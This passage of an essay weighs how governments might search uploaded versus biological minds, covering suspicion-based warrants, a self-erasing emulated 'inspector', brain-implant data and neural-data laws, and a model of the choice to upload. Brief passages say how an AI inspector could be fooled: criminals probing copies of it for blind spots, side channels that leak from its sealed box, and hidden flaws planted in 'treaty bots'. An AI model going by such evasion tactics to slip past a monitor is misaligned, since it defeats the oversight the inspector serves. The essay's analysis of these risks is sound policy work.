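A government could instead monitor a person only after police had evidence against that person in particular. A judge would decide whether the evidence was strong enough, applying the same threshold to uploaded minds and biological humans.

Suppose each Mara orders a chemical that would help make the virus more contagious and that none of her approved projects needs. The judge allows a search in both cases. Officers search biological Mara's house, phone and notebooks. They also search the upload's messages and files, then decode a snapshot of her mind.

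Suppose judges approve a search when the evidence makes guilt 30 percent likely, and 100 people from each group just reach that threshold. About 70 in each group will be innocent. Strangers will have searched the homes of the innocent biological people and the memories of the innocent uploads. A search at this threshold is equally likely to be wrongful for either group, but a wrongful search does far more harm to an upload.

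The law could correct this by requiring more evidence for a search that reveals more, whoever the suspect is. Officers would start with messages, bank accounts and laboratory records for both women. They would need a stronger case to decode the upload's memories. That requirement would also protect biological Mara if officials ever wanted to use the clinic's scanner on her. Some guilty uploads would escape, but biological plotters already have at least as much protection.

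Uploads would also have one advantage as suspects. In *The Age of Em*, a forecast of a society of emulated workers, Hanson (2016) expects archived copies of minds to help courts establish what someone knew and intended. If police accused the upload over an order she placed in June, she could offer a snapshot from May to show that her purpose was innocent. Mara has no comparable record. But once some innocent uploads had opened their memories, jurors might distrust those who refused, so the law would have to forbid courts from treating a refusal as evidence of guilt.

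Searches based on suspicion would miss prisoners nobody knew about and anyone careful enough to leave no evidence. They would also depend heavily on judges. *Intelligence Dissolves Privacy* explains that cost used to limit the police, who would have wasted many hours by reviewing the phone records of everyone in the Los Angeles area after each murder. Cheap technology weakens that limit. If software could decode snapshots for almost nothing, only the legal threshold would keep officials out of uploads' memories, while the cost and difficulty of scanning would still protect biological people.

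### The inspector who forgets

Another approach would allow a search of every upload's mind but withhold nearly all the findings from officials. Shulman proposed an early version in 2010 for treaties between rival states. Teams of copied emulations from each side would look for violations from inside an open-source program that protected them from tampering. They could send only short, public messages, which would make it hard to send hidden code. Regularly restoring the teams to an earlier saved state would erase what they had learned, so a country could admit them without fearing that the inspection would help an enemy attack it.

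Hanson applies the idea to policing. He expects short-lived copies of police officers to study private information and report only the crimes they find. Bostrom and Shulman would use such an inspector to check private computers. At the company that hosts Mara's upload, it might work like this:

1. Parliament chooses one question, such as whether a person is preparing to release a dangerous virus, and publishes it with the inspector's source code.
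2. Each month, the company starts a fresh copy of the inspector in a sealed part of the computer that holds the upload's files.
3. The inspector reads whatever it needs to answer the question.
4. After a fixed time, it sends out a single "yes" or "no".
5. The company erases everything in the sealed part, including the inspector's memories, and uses the same saved inspector the next month.

Officials would never receive a snapshot, so there would be no government archive to steal. The upload's friends could confide in her again if they trusted the system and were not planning to release a virus.

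Hanson explains the reasons for the fixed time and the single answer in *Bits Of Secrets*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias. He imagines someone who wants to convince an associate of something without revealing the reasons. Copies of both people talk inside an isolated box, the associate's copy sends out "yes" or "no", and the box is then wiped. Hanson warns that the length of the conversation could carry extra information, as could traces of which sources the copies consulted. One copy might also threaten the other to get the answer it wanted, so he suggests adding an independent judge who can declare the result void. He says people might use such a box to prove to investigators that they hold no stolen goods. An upload could volunteer for an inspection in the same way.

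Engineers already face part of this problem with AI services that are meant to wipe a user's data after each request. Cryptography Engineering's *The future of Siri* finds this promise convincing as long as the AI only processes what it receives, but notes that an assistant with no outside contact is useless for all but the simplest tasks. An inspector who wanted to know whether the upload's order was innocent might need to look up the chemical, and the search would give a clue about what the inspector had found. The company could avoid this by putting the same large reference library in the box every time.

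The machine would also have to be built so that the inspector's forgetting left no copy behind. According to *Frontiers Workshop Report 1* (2026) from FPF, a privacy think tank, engineering choices determine whether data leaves a building, and no contract can fully undo them. If the company's computer automatically backed up the sealed part, a copy of the data would remain after the inspector forgot it.

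#### Can anyone trust the inspector?

Bostrom and Shulman suggest making the inspector's source code public so that everyone can verify how it works. This would be a good check on a simple program, but the inspector has to understand a human mind, so it would probably be an emulation or a large neural network. Its code would be mostly numbers that nobody could fully interpret. Citizens would also need proof that the company was running the published version. A criminal could download the inspector, test it on copies of himself and learn which thoughts it overlooked.

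Another danger is hidden flaws, which Bostrom and Shulman discuss in connection with "treaty bots", AI systems that two distrustful parties would build to enforce an agreement. If the parties build one together, the more skilled party might plant a weakness that the other cannot detect. The less skilled party could instead design the bot and let the other inspect it, but that party might not be able to design one that is good enough. In Mara's country, organisations of uploads could design the inspector and the government could decide whether to accept it. That would give uploads some protection against an inspector with secret instructions to report their political leaders.

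An honest inspector could still serve a bad government. If Parliament made it a crime to criticise ministers and told the inspector to report any crime, the inspector would report critics. Shulman notes that large numbers of identical, trusted emulations could enforce a liberal democratic constitution or create "an appalling and permanent totalitarianism".

Officials could also learn a lot from one-word answers if they could choose the questions. Fourteen yes-or-no questions are enough to find a four-digit code, because the answers can distinguish 16,384 possibilities, and twenty are enough to pick out one person from a million. The law would therefore have to fix the question and limit how often officials could ask it. Twelve answers a year to the same question about viruses would reveal very little about an innocent person.

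Mistakes would be harder to fix. If few uploads were dangerous, most of those the inspector flagged would be innocent, as in mass screening for a rare disease. A second inspector with a different design might clear most of them, but only if the two made unrelated mistakes, and both might mistake a virologist's ordinary work for a threat. Nobody could ask the inspector for its reasons after it had forgotten them. A law requiring it to explain each "yes" would help accused people defend themselves, but it would also reveal more of their minds to officials.

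The inspector might bear a heavy burden if it were conscious. If it spent what felt like one day on each upload, monthly inspections of ten million uploads would take about 330,000 years of experience every year, and no one would remember any of it. Hanson expects emulations to see ending a copy after a short task as choosing not to remember something, not as death. Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* of Hanson's book adds that people who feel this way would be the ones to volunteer. Their willingness would make the practice easier to defend, though a program that felt nothing would be better. *LLM-Secured Systems* explores using language models as gatekeepers for private data, but says that demanding uses would need robustly tested models.

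The forgetting inspector would miss plans made after its last visit and anything its question did not cover. It could find the man's prisoner if the government sent it into his server with a question about captives. It could also search biological Mara's phone and computer under the same rules, which would be fairer than searching only the upload, but it could read the upload's thoughts and not hers.

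### Protections the upload holds herself

In a passage that Chomanski quotes, Sandberg recommends that emulated people have strict privacy and legal protection or ownership of the hardware they run on, which is "in a sense their physical bodies". He adds that encrypted simulation or tamper-resistant hardware might help.

There is a strong case for uploads owning the hardware they run on. A Slate Star Codex review raises the concern that an employer could control a worker's reward centres, the parts of the brain that produce pleasure and motivation. The reviewer thinks this would be more abject than slavery, since a slave can at least want to be free. An upload who owned her computer and held the only key to her files could prevent both employers and officials from controlling her reward centres.

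Under this arrangement nobody would look inside an upload's mind, so officials would miss any plan that left no outward sign. The law would also have to distinguish an upload's right to the machine that runs her from an ordinary owner's right to privacy. Otherwise the man with the server could use it to keep inspectors away from his prisoner. On Sandberg's principle, the prisoner has a claim to the part of the server that runs her, but she needs someone outside to discover her.

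If an upload encrypted her mind, the forgetting inspector could not read it. The writer Cory Doctorow argues on his blog, Pluralistic (2025), that nobody can make encryption that works or fails depending on whose secrets it protects. If the upload's hardware had a secret entrance for the inspector, thieves could look for it too. The upload could run the inspector herself and publish the answer, but she would have to prove that she had run it on her current mind and not on a harmless snapshot from last year.

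#### Who guards the guards?

Chomanski objects that Sandberg proposes his protections because ordinary people cannot be trusted with power over emulations, yet ordinary people would have to enforce them. He compares the problem to child protection. He reports that several studies found that investigations by child protective services had no effect on children's wellbeing, and he cites anecdotal evidence that some officials abused their position. Democratic control might restrain the enforcers, but he doubts that voters would care enough about emulations to study the rules that protect them.

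This objection works better against laws than against encryption. A law against reading the upload's files protects her only if somebody enforces it, while an encrypted file stays unreadable even if the police do nothing. She would still have to trust whoever built the hardware. At most, the objection shows that no single enforcer deserves complete trust. Judges, journalists and rival agencies are fallible too, but a corrupt official has more to fear when several of them can expose him.

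Chomanski's own solution is competition. Emulations who earned money could pay private agencies to protect them and switch agencies if they were unhappy. Each agency would have a reason to watch for abuse by others, since every badly protected emulation would be a potential customer. Alternatively, emulations could choose their citizenship, and governments would compete for their taxes by treating them well. If an upload is the same person as the original, Mara could have signed a contract with an agency before her scan. Chomanski calls these "merely schematic solutions" and does not rule out the democratic alternative.

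His plan would help uploads who are already fairly free, because it gives them a way to leave. It would do much less for the prisoner on the server, who cannot earn money, compare prices or sign a contract. An agency would have to find her first, and to search private computers it would need powers like those of the inspectors Chomanski distrusts. Poor uploads would struggle too. Hanson predicts that competition among copies would push wages down to little more than the cost of running a copy, leaving little to spend on protection.

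Switching agencies may also protect an upload less than it seems to. If an agency needs access to her files to defend her, it could keep a copy when she leaves. Chomanski's argument requires agencies to be independent of one another, but a few large ones might agree not to compete. The public would also have reason to object, because agencies would attract customers by promising to resist police searches. A country could likewise attract uploads by promising never to inspect anyone, and a virus made there could spread to other countries.

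Letting people choose their citizenship could even reverse the inequality. If governments let uploads leave freely, an upload might send her files abroad in an afternoon, while a biological human like Mara would have to find a home, a job and a visa.

### The two Maras under each design

| Design | Biological Mara | Uploaded Mara | Inequality that survives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boundary monitoring for everyone | Officials see her virus orders, laboratory visits and heavy computer use | Officials see the same things | She has fewer ways to talk or act without leaving a record |
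| Search on individual suspicion | Officers search her home, phone and notebooks | Officers search her files and her memories | A wrongful search costs her much more |
| The inspector who forgets | It could search her devices, but not her thoughts | It reads her whole mind and reports one answer | Only her thoughts are open to a search without suspicion |
| Protections the upload holds | Her skull protects her thoughts at no cost | She needs her own hardware, encryption and perhaps a paid agency | Her privacy depends on money, technology and other people's honesty |

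Mara's government could combine these designs to reduce the inequalities. Boundary monitoring would produce the evidence, and a judge would decide whether it justified a search. If it did, a forgetting inspector could search the upload's memories in place of the officers and answer only the judge's question. An innocent upload would still have had her mind searched, but the inspector would remember nothing about her.

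The upload could hold the only key to her files and face a penalty if she refused a judge's order to unlock them. There would then be no official means of access for thieves to exploit. Britain already punishes suspects who defy a lawful order to hand over an encryption key. A guilty upload might prefer that punishment to the one for planning an attack. In this respect she would be in much the same position as Mara, who could refuse to enter a scanner, or frustrate the scan by thinking about animals.

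## Where would people with brain implants and partly uploaded people fall?

Mara's mind runs entirely on neurons and her upload's runs entirely on a computer, so officials can easily tell which of them a substrate-based rule covers. They would have more trouble classifying a partial upload, a person whose mind runs partly on a computer and partly in a living brain. Nobody is a partial upload yet. The closest today are people with a brain-computer interface, a device that records or stimulates brain activity and exchanges signals with a computer.

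### What implants read and write in 2026

By March 2026, about 100 people had received experimental implants that record from the brain to restore movement or communication, according to BCI Intel, an anonymous online tracker. Many more have implants that mainly send signals into the brain. The tracker counts over 200,000 people with deep brain stimulators, which use electrical pulses to treat conditions such as Parkinson's disease, and over 8,000 with a device for severe epilepsy.

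Neuralink had 21 participants in its brain implant trials in January 2026 and more than 30 by November. Some have typed up to 40 words a minute by imagining finger movements, according to Tesla Mag's *Neuralink : 21 participants, des essais dans 4 pays, une voix rendue* (2026). The implant is still experimental, but on 25 November the company announced that US regulators would let it start a pivotal trial, which is meant to produce the evidence for approving a device. Engadget's *Neuralink receives FDA approval for 'pivotal' brain implant trial in ALS patients* (2026) reports that the trial will be open to people with ALS, a disease that gradually paralyses the body. Neuralink is also running a trial to decode speech and plans another to restore sight. A rival, Paradromics, expected to perform the first surgery in its own speech trial in the first half of 2026.

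The best published results for speech come from a university team. Casey Harrell, a man with ALS whose speech strangers cannot understand, has 256 electrodes in the part of his brain that controls speech movements. When he tries to talk, software turns the signals into text and can read it aloud in a copy of his old voice. *Long-term independent use of an intracortical brain–computer interface* (Card, Singer-Clark and colleagues, 2026) reports that he used the system at home for more than 3,800 hours over nearly two years, kept a full-time job and produced 183,060 sentences at an average of 56 words a minute, compared with about six using his head-controlled mouse. Earlier laboratory studies had reached 62 and 78 words a minute, while ordinary conversation runs at about 160, according to *Toward the Clinical Translation of Implantable Brain–Computer Interfaces for Motor Impairment*.

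When Harrell tried to repeat sentences from a screen, the software got more than 99 percent of words right if he made sounds. It got 96.5 percent right if he only moved his face, which let him go faster. The software did less well in everyday conversation, where he rated 53 percent of his sentences as exactly right, corrected another 13 percent himself and called 26 percent mostly right. Even so, these results are far better than anyone has achieved without surgery.

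### Decoding words that nobody tried to say

Harrell's system is meant to decode what he tries to say aloud. Kunz, Abramovich Krasa and colleagues (2025), in *Inner speech in motor cortex and implications for speech neuroprostheses*, tested whether implants like his could also pick up inner speech, the words people say silently to themselves. Their four participants, including Harrell, had electrodes in the motor cortex, which controls movement. Three had ALS and one had had a stroke.

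The participants first tried to say seven short words, then imagined saying them, heard them and read them silently. In three of the four participants, software could identify the word better than chance (one in seven) during each activity. For one woman, it identified 73 percent of the words she imagined saying and 98 percent of those she tried to say aloud. Her brain activity followed similar patterns in both tasks, but the patterns were weaker when she only imagined the word.

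Three participants then imagined whole sentences while a decoder interpreted them in real time. With a 50-word vocabulary, it got 14, 24 and 33 percent of words wrong. With a 125,000-word vocabulary, which the team tried with two of the participants, the error rate ranged from 26 to 54 percent.

All of these people were imagining words because researchers had asked them to. To study private inner speech, Kunz and colleagues gave participants tasks that people often do by talking to themselves. One woman had to remember a sequence of three arrows and then move a joystick in those directions. The software could decode what she was remembering from activity in the speech area of her brain. It couldn't do so when she remembered a drawing of the same movements, presumably because she pictured the drawing instead of putting it into words, as she had with the arrows. Two other participants counted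 coloured shapes on a screen, and the numbers the decoder produced tended to rise as they counted. But when the team asked people to think about things like a favourite film quotation, the output was mostly gibberish. Nobody has yet decoded complete, intelligible sentences from free thought, even with implants.

The team tested two safeguards. The first was to train the decoder on inner speech labelled as silence, so that it learned to ignore it. This works because trying to speak produces a distinct signal, even in a man who can move only his eyes. The training stopped the decoder from producing private words without making it worse at decoding attempted speech, though the team tested this only on recordings. The second safeguard was a password, a particular phrase the participant had to imagine to unlock the decoder. In live tests with one woman, the decoder responded correctly 98.75 percent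 of the time.

Both safeguards protect a patient from accidents, such as her device reading out a private remark about a visitor. They would not protect her from a government that obtained the raw recordings, because the signals still contain her inner speech and officials could train a decoder without the safeguards. Even a decoder trained only on attempted speech decoded inner speech better than chance.

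### Where the recordings go

Neuralink's implant has more than 1,000 electrodes and sends its signals by Bluetooth to a nearby computer or tablet, according to *Neuralink Trial Participant Audrey Crews Creates Art With Her Mind*, a blog post by the retailer Basenor. Harrell's electrodes are wired to four networked computers on a cart in his home. Their software works out which speech sounds he is attempting, then the most likely words. His team saves these sessions to train better decoders, except when he turns on a "privacy mode".

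Data can also travel much further. According to The News International's *Neuralink brain implant trials reach 50,000 hours*, Neuralink says that participants have streamed more than 50,000 hours of recordings, over 9,000 of them from its first patient, and that it is using the recordings to improve its software. In October its engineers let one man start a task on his computer by thinking "Hey Neuralink", which passes the request to Grok, an AI system made by another of Musk's companies. They also let him phone his wife with a synthetic voice, according to Tesla Mag's *Neuralink : privé de parole, il téléphone de nouveau à sa femme*. Both features are prototypes tested with one person, and the company has published no figures on their accuracy.

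| Where the data are | What officials could obtain there | Level of access |
|---|---|---|
| The implant | Signals from a tiny part of the brain | Raw material for decoding, but no snapshot |
| The nearby computer | Words and movements the software decodes, and messages the person sends | Decoded content and boundary monitoring |
| A remote server | Records of use, stored recordings and requests to an AI system | Account records and boundary monitoring, plus decoded content if officials build a decoder |

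Officials could not take a snapshot of the patient's brain or experiment on a copy at any of these points, because a thousand electrodes cannot capture the state of 86 billion neurons. But the patient could not spoil a recording that already existed, just as an upload could not spoil its saved files.

### What the law protects

Six US states have passed laws on neural data, information obtained by measuring the activity of a person's nervous system. Colorado and California passed theirs in 2024, Montana and Connecticut in 2025, and Vermont in 2026, according to Pluribus News' *States race to protect your brain waves as neurotech goes mainstream*. Delaware's governor signed the sixth law in September 2026.

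State laws on neural data differ in strength. The Colorado Sun (2025) reports that Colorado and Montana require businesses to get consent before collecting or using neural data, while California lets people limit what a business does with it. From January 2027, businesses in Delaware will need consent and will have to show that their use of the data is reasonably necessary for a disclosed purpose, according to National Law Review's *Delaware Consumer Privacy and Data-Breach Law Updates* (2026).

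Some legal definitions of neural data leave large gaps. Colorado's covers only data used or intended for identifying someone (Mathews 2025, *Comparing New Neural Data Privacy Laws In 4 States*). A company decoding speech from a patient's implant already knows who the patient is, so it could argue that the law does not apply.

The United States has no federal law specifically on neural data. HIPAA, the main health privacy law, covers recordings made in medical settings but not those from most consumer devices, and Congress has not passed any of the neural data bills introduced so far, according to Revision Legal's *Neural Data Added to Consumer Privacy Laws*. One of those bills, the MIND Act of 2025, would direct the Federal Trade Commission to study how companies handle neural data.

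These state laws mainly restrict businesses, and would not stop police with a warrant from demanding recordings. Police in Ohio have already used data from an implant against its owner, though it was a pacemaker rather than a brain implant. In 2016, a fire damaged Ross Compton's house in Middletown. He told police that he had packed his belongings into bags, broken a window with his cane and thrown the bags out. He had a serious heart condition, so police got a warrant for his pacemaker's heart data. A cardiologist who reviewed it thought it highly improbable that Compton could have done all this so quickly. Prosecutors charged him with arson and insurance fraud, and a judge allowed the evidence, but Compton died before trial.

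Compton could not leave his pacemaker at home as a suspect might leave a phone, because he needed it to stay well. Police suspected him of a particular crime and asked a judge before collecting its data, so the case does not support monthly inspections of everyone with a pacemaker. It does suggest that a court would not treat data as off limits merely because it came from inside someone's body.

### Replacing a brain a few neurons at a time

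Today's implants add a device to a working brain. In what Chalmers calls gradual uploading, devices would replace the brain itself. Tiny robots would enter the brain, and each would attach to one neuron, learn how it responds to its inputs and which other neurons it connects to, and then take its place. The robot might transfer the neuron's work by radio to a computer outside the body. It would then move to another neuron, and the process would continue until the computer was doing everything the brain used to do.

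Replacing a brain gradually could take hours or years. Chalmers expects that once people had friends and relatives with partly replaced brains who behaved normally, few would seriously doubt that such people were conscious.

A government with a substrate-based rule would have to decide when to start inspecting people with brain implants or partly uploaded minds. If it inspected anyone with any device in the brain, it would have to inspect hundreds of thousands of people with stimulators. If it waited until the last neuron was gone, people could avoid inspection forever by keeping one. With any threshold in between, someone would lose the privacy of her thoughts by replacing one more neuron. Chalmers doubts that consciousness could vanish so abruptly. A legal right can end that abruptly, but the government should be able to explain why it does.

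No cutoff based on how much of a person's brain is digital would work, because that percentage does not measure anything that justifies a search. Someone whose brain is 60 percent digital is no more dangerous than someone whose brain is 40 percent digital. Officials can just reach more of her mind easily. Speed limits are somewhat arbitrary too, but they work because driving faster is always more dangerous.

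It is unclear how to measure what percentage of a person is digital. The cerebral cortex, which handles much of perception, planning and memory, contains only about 16 billion of the brain's 86 billion neurons. Replacing half of the cortex and the wiring beneath it would make a person about 9 percent digital by number of neurons, but about 40 percent by weight. The cerebellum, best known for coordinating movement, has about 69 billion neurons. A patient with an artificial cerebellum would be 80 percent digital by number of neurons, even if all her memories were still in living cells.

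Some devices may not be clearly digital or biological. In November 2026, Neuralink received a patent on a brain interface made from living neurons, according to Inside BCI's *Neuralink is granted a US patent on a brain interface* (2026). Surgeons would place neurons grown outside the body on the surface of the brain, and the neurons would grow into it. A camera or electrodes would read their activity, and light would send signals back. Officials would have to decide whether those neurons counted as part of the patient's brain or part of the machine.

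### Three rules for one patient

Suppose Daniel manages the laboratory where Mara works and holds the key to its virus freezer. After an accident, he cannot form lasting memories, so surgeons give him a prosthetic memory that stores each new memory and returns it to his brain when he needs it. Ten years later, a disease starts killing neurons in his cortex. Doctors replace half of his cortex using Chalmers's method, and a computer he carries runs the replacement.

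The government could inspect only his devices. Officials could then read everything he had stored since the accident, including what his wife and Mara had told him. They could not search his older memories directly, but if he thought about his wedding, the device might store the recollection as a new memory. A log of what he retrieved would also show what his living brain was thinking about, so officials would know if he recalled the freezer's alarm code at three in the morning.

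The cortical replacement would reveal much more. To work, it would have to receive the signals that Daniel's living neurons used to send to the dead ones, so officials could constantly record signals from the living half of his cortex. Kunz and colleagues found traces of private counting in signals from a few small patches of motor cortex, and Daniel's computer would receive vastly more. At that stage, inspecting "only the device" would come close to inspecting his whole mind.

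People planning a crime could get around this rule by choosing which parts of their brains to replace. They might accept an artificial cerebellum but refuse a prosthetic memory. Daniel would have no such choice because of his injuries, so the rule would probably expose ordinary patients more often than careful criminals.

Alternatively, the government could inspect the whole person once half of the brain was digital. Daniel would keep his privacy after the first operation. After the second, he would be far below the halfway mark if officials counted neurons, slightly below it if they weighed the brain, and exactly on it if they considered only the cortex. If he crossed it, they would take a snapshot of the digital part and use the clinic's scanner on the rest, searching living neurons that they would not be allowed to search in Mara's head.

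This rule would be easy to get around. A patient could have 49 percent of his brain replaced and stop, or pay for transplanted living neurons to bring the percentage down. The government could also abuse the rule by changing what it counted whenever it wanted to inspect somebody.

A third rule would ignore the devices and treat Daniel exactly as it treats Mara. Officials would need evidence against him and a judge's permission to search the memories in either half of his mind.

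Criminals would also try to abuse this rule. An upload might link herself to a few living neurons in a dish and claim to be a patient with a very large implant, though this would matter only if uploads had less protection than Daniel. A man could hide stolen files, or even a captive upload, on the computer that ran part of his cortex, and say that nobody was allowed to search his brain. To prevent this, the law would have to protect the programs Daniel uses to remember and think, but not everything else on the same computer.

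| Rule | With the prosthetic memory | With half the cortex replaced | How people could avoid it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspect only the device | Officials read every memory since the accident, and learn which ones he recalls | They also receive signals from his living cortex | Choose which parts to replace |
| Inspect the whole person at 50 percent | Officials read nothing | They read everything or nothing, depending on how they measure | Stop at 49 percent or add living neurons |
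| Ignore the device | Officials need evidence and a judge | Officials need evidence and a judge | Hide other things on the same computer |

Ignoring the device seems the best of the three options, because the loophole can be closed without reading Daniel's thoughts. An inspector could check whether his computer was running anybody else's mind, as he might check any other powerful computer. Some borderline cases would remain. In *The Extended Mind* (1998), Chalmers and the philosopher Andy Clark argued that a notebook can be part of the memory of a man with Alzheimer's disease if he always carries it and trusts what it says. Police can already search a notebook with a warrant, so judges would have to decide whether a device was more like a notebook or a brain.

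The state laws on neural data would not help Daniel much. They protect information obtained by measuring a nervous system, and the files in his prosthetic memory might not qualify. As more of his cortex moved to the computer, the laws would cover less of his mind.

### People who need an implant to speak

Daniel's story is imaginary, but a rule that let officials inspect the device would already affect Harrell. He has produced nearly two million words through his implant, including conversations with his family. If officials could read whatever passed through it, they would have a transcript of those conversations, while his neighbours could talk at home without leaving a record. Officials would probably also forbid him to use privacy mode, since anyone planning a crime would turn it on.

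Patients like Harrell did not choose to lose their speech, and some cannot give up their devices without losing contact with everyone they know. *Stage-Based Communication Rehabilitation in Amyotrophic Lateral Sclerosis (ALS)* describes a patient who used an implant for seven years. It was at first a backup to eye tracking, but became the patient's only means of communication as the disease took away control of their eyes. Under such a rule, this patient would have to accept inspection or lose the ability to communicate.

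The government might argue that it was inspecting a type of device, not targeting disability. But nearly everyone with a brain implant today is a patient, so the inspections would in practice single out disabled people. The Americans with Disabilities Act forbids state and local governments to discriminate against people because of a disability, and requires reasonable changes to policies that would otherwise have that effect. A court might accept the government's argument if healthy people had implants too.

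A more promising reply would be to exempt medical devices. Officials would then have to separate treatment from enhancement, and *Cyborg Mind* (MacKellar, 2019) lists where to draw that line among the unanswered questions about brain interfaces. A prosthetic memory that worked as well as Daniel's old one would be a treatment, but one that kept him from ever forgetting anything might be hard to classify.

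An exemption based on need would also be difficult to deny to uploads. Suppose Mara had been dying and had uploaded herself to survive. Harrell needs his computer to speak, while her upload would need one to speak, think and stay alive. Since her need would be greater, a government that exempted him and inspected her would have to do so on the grounds that he still had a living brain, which is the distinction that the exemption was supposed to replace.

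## How would unequal inspection affect the choice to upload?

Harrell and Daniel needed their devices, but a healthy person could choose whether to upload. A government that inspected only digital persons would give her a reason to stay biological. The rule might deter few people or many, and they might mostly be the people officials most want to find.

### A model of the choice

Every number in this model is invented. Apart from inspection, uploading has a net benefit of 0.6 for everyone. Monthly inspection causes a loss of privacy that ranges evenly across people from 0, for someone who would not care, to 1, for someone who would find it unbearable. A person uploads if the benefit is larger than the extra privacy loss from uploading.

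If officials inspect only uploads, everyone with a cost below 0.6 uploads, which is 60 percent of the population. If officials inspect nobody, or inspect everybody equally, everyone uploads. A woman with a cost of 0.9 hates the inspections, but under equal inspection she would face them in her biological body too, so staying there would gain her nothing. The choice depends on the difference between how officials treat the two groups, not on the overall amount of inspection.

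The overall amount of inspection still affects how well off people are. When officials inspect everybody, the 40 percent with costs above 0.6 are worse off than in a world with neither uploading nor inspection, even though all of them upload.

The unequal rule also harms people whom officials never inspect. Those who upload lose 0.3 on average, half of the 0.6 that uploading is worth to them. Those who stay biological keep their privacy but miss the whole 0.6. Across the population, the rule eliminates 70 percent of the potential benefit of uploading, and more than half of that loss falls on people who never upload.

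Inspecting everyone under the same rules might still affect uploads more than biological people, because a scan of a living brain reveals much less than a snapshot of an uploaded mind. If a biological person lost only a fifth as much privacy from a scan as an upload loses from a snapshot, she would still lose the other four-fifths by uploading. In the model, 75 percent of people would then upload.

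### Who stays behind

Now suppose 10,000 of the one million citizens are dangerous and know it. Inspection could send them to prison, so their costs are higher, spread evenly from 0.5 to 1.5.

When officials inspect only uploads, 594,000 of the 990,000 harmless people upload, but only 1,000 of the 10,000 dangerous people do, those with costs below 0.6. Dangerous people therefore make up about 0.17 percent of uploads and 2.2 percent of those who stay biological, compared with 1 percent of the whole population.

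This weakens the case for the rule, because officials search 595,000 minds while nine out of ten dangerous people remain where nobody can search them. The rule also makes a larger share of alarms false. Suppose a test catches 99 percent of dangerous people and wrongly flags 1 percent of harmless ones. If all one million people had uploaded, half of those flagged would be dangerous. Under the rule, the test would flag 990 dangerous uploads and 5,940 harmless ones, so one in seven of those flagged would be dangerous.

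A defender could reply that the rule has kept 9,000 dangerous people from gaining an upload's speed and ability to copy itself. That is a benefit, but the rule has also kept 396,000 harmless people from uploading, and a government could withhold extra speed and copies from dangerous people without inspecting anyone's thoughts.

In the model, nearly 98 percent of the people who stay biological are harmless, and many of them might stay to protect what others have told them in confidence. Officials might still be tempted to treat staying biological as suspicious.

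### Would dangerous people want to upload?

The selection could also run the other way, since an upload's abilities might be worth most to someone planning a crime, who could use copies instead of accomplices. The table shows what happens if uploading is worth more than 0.6 to dangerous people and everything else stays the same.

| What uploading is worth to dangerous people | Dangerous people who upload | Dangerous share of uploads | Dangerous share of those who stay biological |
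|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 1,000 | 0.17% | 2.2% |
| 1.1 | 6,000 | 1% | 1% |
| 1.3 | 8,000 | 1.3% | 0.5% |

The two groups become equally dangerous only when uploading is worth nearly twice as much to dangerous people as to everyone else. Above that ratio, the rule inspects the more dangerous group. Nobody knows which row is closest to the truth.

The model also assumes that dangerous people know they are dangerous when they choose whether to upload. Mara's upload, for example, became furious only after the scan. People like her would upload at the same rate as everyone else, which would make the two groups more similar in how dangerous they are. Overconfident criminals who expected to fool the inspectors would have the same effect.

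One psychological study bears on the worry that the wrong people would be most eager to upload. Laakasuo, Repo and colleagues (2021), in *The dark path to eternal life*, asked 1,007 English-speaking adults to judge a story about a scientist who uploads himself neuron by neuron, much as in Chalmers's gradual uploading, until his body collapses and he wakes up inside the computer. Participants who scored highly on Machiavellianism, a tendency to manipulate others for personal gain, approved of his decision more.

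The correlation was 0.18, so Machiavellianism accounted for about 3 percent of the variation in approval. The researchers had predicted that psychopathy would matter, but that link was weak and disappeared in some versions of the analysis. They turned to Machiavellianism afterwards, so that result needs an independent test. Participants also judged only whether the scientist had acted rightly, which doesn't show whether they would want to upload themselves. The story did not involve a government that would read the scientist's thoughts.

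### How people already avoid being watched

No one has had to choose between uploading and privacy, but many people have had to choose between a useful service and staying out of official records. *Surveillance and System Avoidance* (Brayne, 2014) tested whether Americans who had dealt with the police or courts avoided institutions that must record who their users are. Its main source was a national survey of about 15,000 people aged 18 to 26.

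After allowing for differences in background, health insurance, drug use and criminal behaviour, people who had been in contact with the police or courts had 31 percent higher odds of going without medical care they thought they needed. They also had 19 percent higher odds of having no bank account and 31 percent higher odds of neither working nor studying. They were no less likely to volunteer or join religious groups, which keep fewer records, so a general reluctance to join things probably doesn't explain the pattern.

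Brayne then matched people who had been arrested, convicted or jailed with similar people who had not. Of the first group, 32 percent had gone without needed medical care and 41 percent had no bank account, compared with 28 percent and 30 percent of the second. Brayne also followed the same people over time and found that those who came into contact with the police or courts between two surveys had 48 percent higher odds of starting to skip medical care.

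Many employers reject applicants with criminal records, so fear of surveillance is not the only possible explanation. Doctors do not turn patients away for that reason, which makes the medical results better evidence of avoidance. People the police had stopped but never arrested skipped medical care about as often as those with convictions, but they were no less likely to have a bank account.

These findings suggest that some people would give up a medical benefit to stay out of a system that records them. A dying patient might even refuse an upload that would save her. But the differences between the matched groups were 4 and 11 percentage points, much smaller than the 40 points by which the invented rule reduces uploading. The effect of monthly mind reading could be larger than those differences, because it is far more intrusive than a hospital's records. It could also be smaller, because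 Brayne's subjects, unlike most people deciding whether to upload, had already had trouble with the police.

Being watched can also make people more politically active. *Race, space, and surveillance* (Remster and Kramer, 2018) used the same survey and found avoidance among people of every race. According to a summary in The Society Pages, people whom police had stopped were also more likely to attend political rallies and contact government officials. An upload who resented the inspections might therefore campaign against them. But in the model, people upload only if their privacy cost is 0.6 or less, so those who would object most strongly to inspection remain biological.

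### Protecting other people's secrets

A person might avoid uploading for someone else's sake. Alsan and Yang (2018), in *Fear and the Safety Net*, studied a similar situation under Secure Communities, an American immigration enforcement programme that began in 2008. Federal officials used fingerprints to check the immigration status of anyone local police arrested. The programme reached counties at different times. More than 90 percent of the people officials asked police to hold were Hispanic.

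Alsan and Yang looked at poor households headed by Hispanic citizens, whom the government could not deport. They compared changes in these households with changes in white and black households in the same counties, and with counties that had not yet joined the programme. After the programme arrived, the share of Hispanic households receiving food stamps fell by 2.1 percentage points, about a tenth of the previous level. The share receiving Supplemental Security Income, which supports poor people who are old or disabled, fell by 1.6 points, or about 30 percent.

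The most likely reason is that citizens feared exposing relatives or friends who were not citizens. The declines were larger where more households included both citizens and non-citizens. They almost disappeared in sanctuary cities, where local authorities did not always cooperate with the federal programme.

Someone thinking of uploading would have the same worry, with better grounds for it, because a snapshot would reveal everything her brother had ever told her, while a food stamp form might reveal an address. In the model, her privacy cost would include his. The study also shows that deterrence has limits. Most families who were receiving food stamps before the programme arrived kept receiving them because they needed the food, and many people might likewise need to upload.

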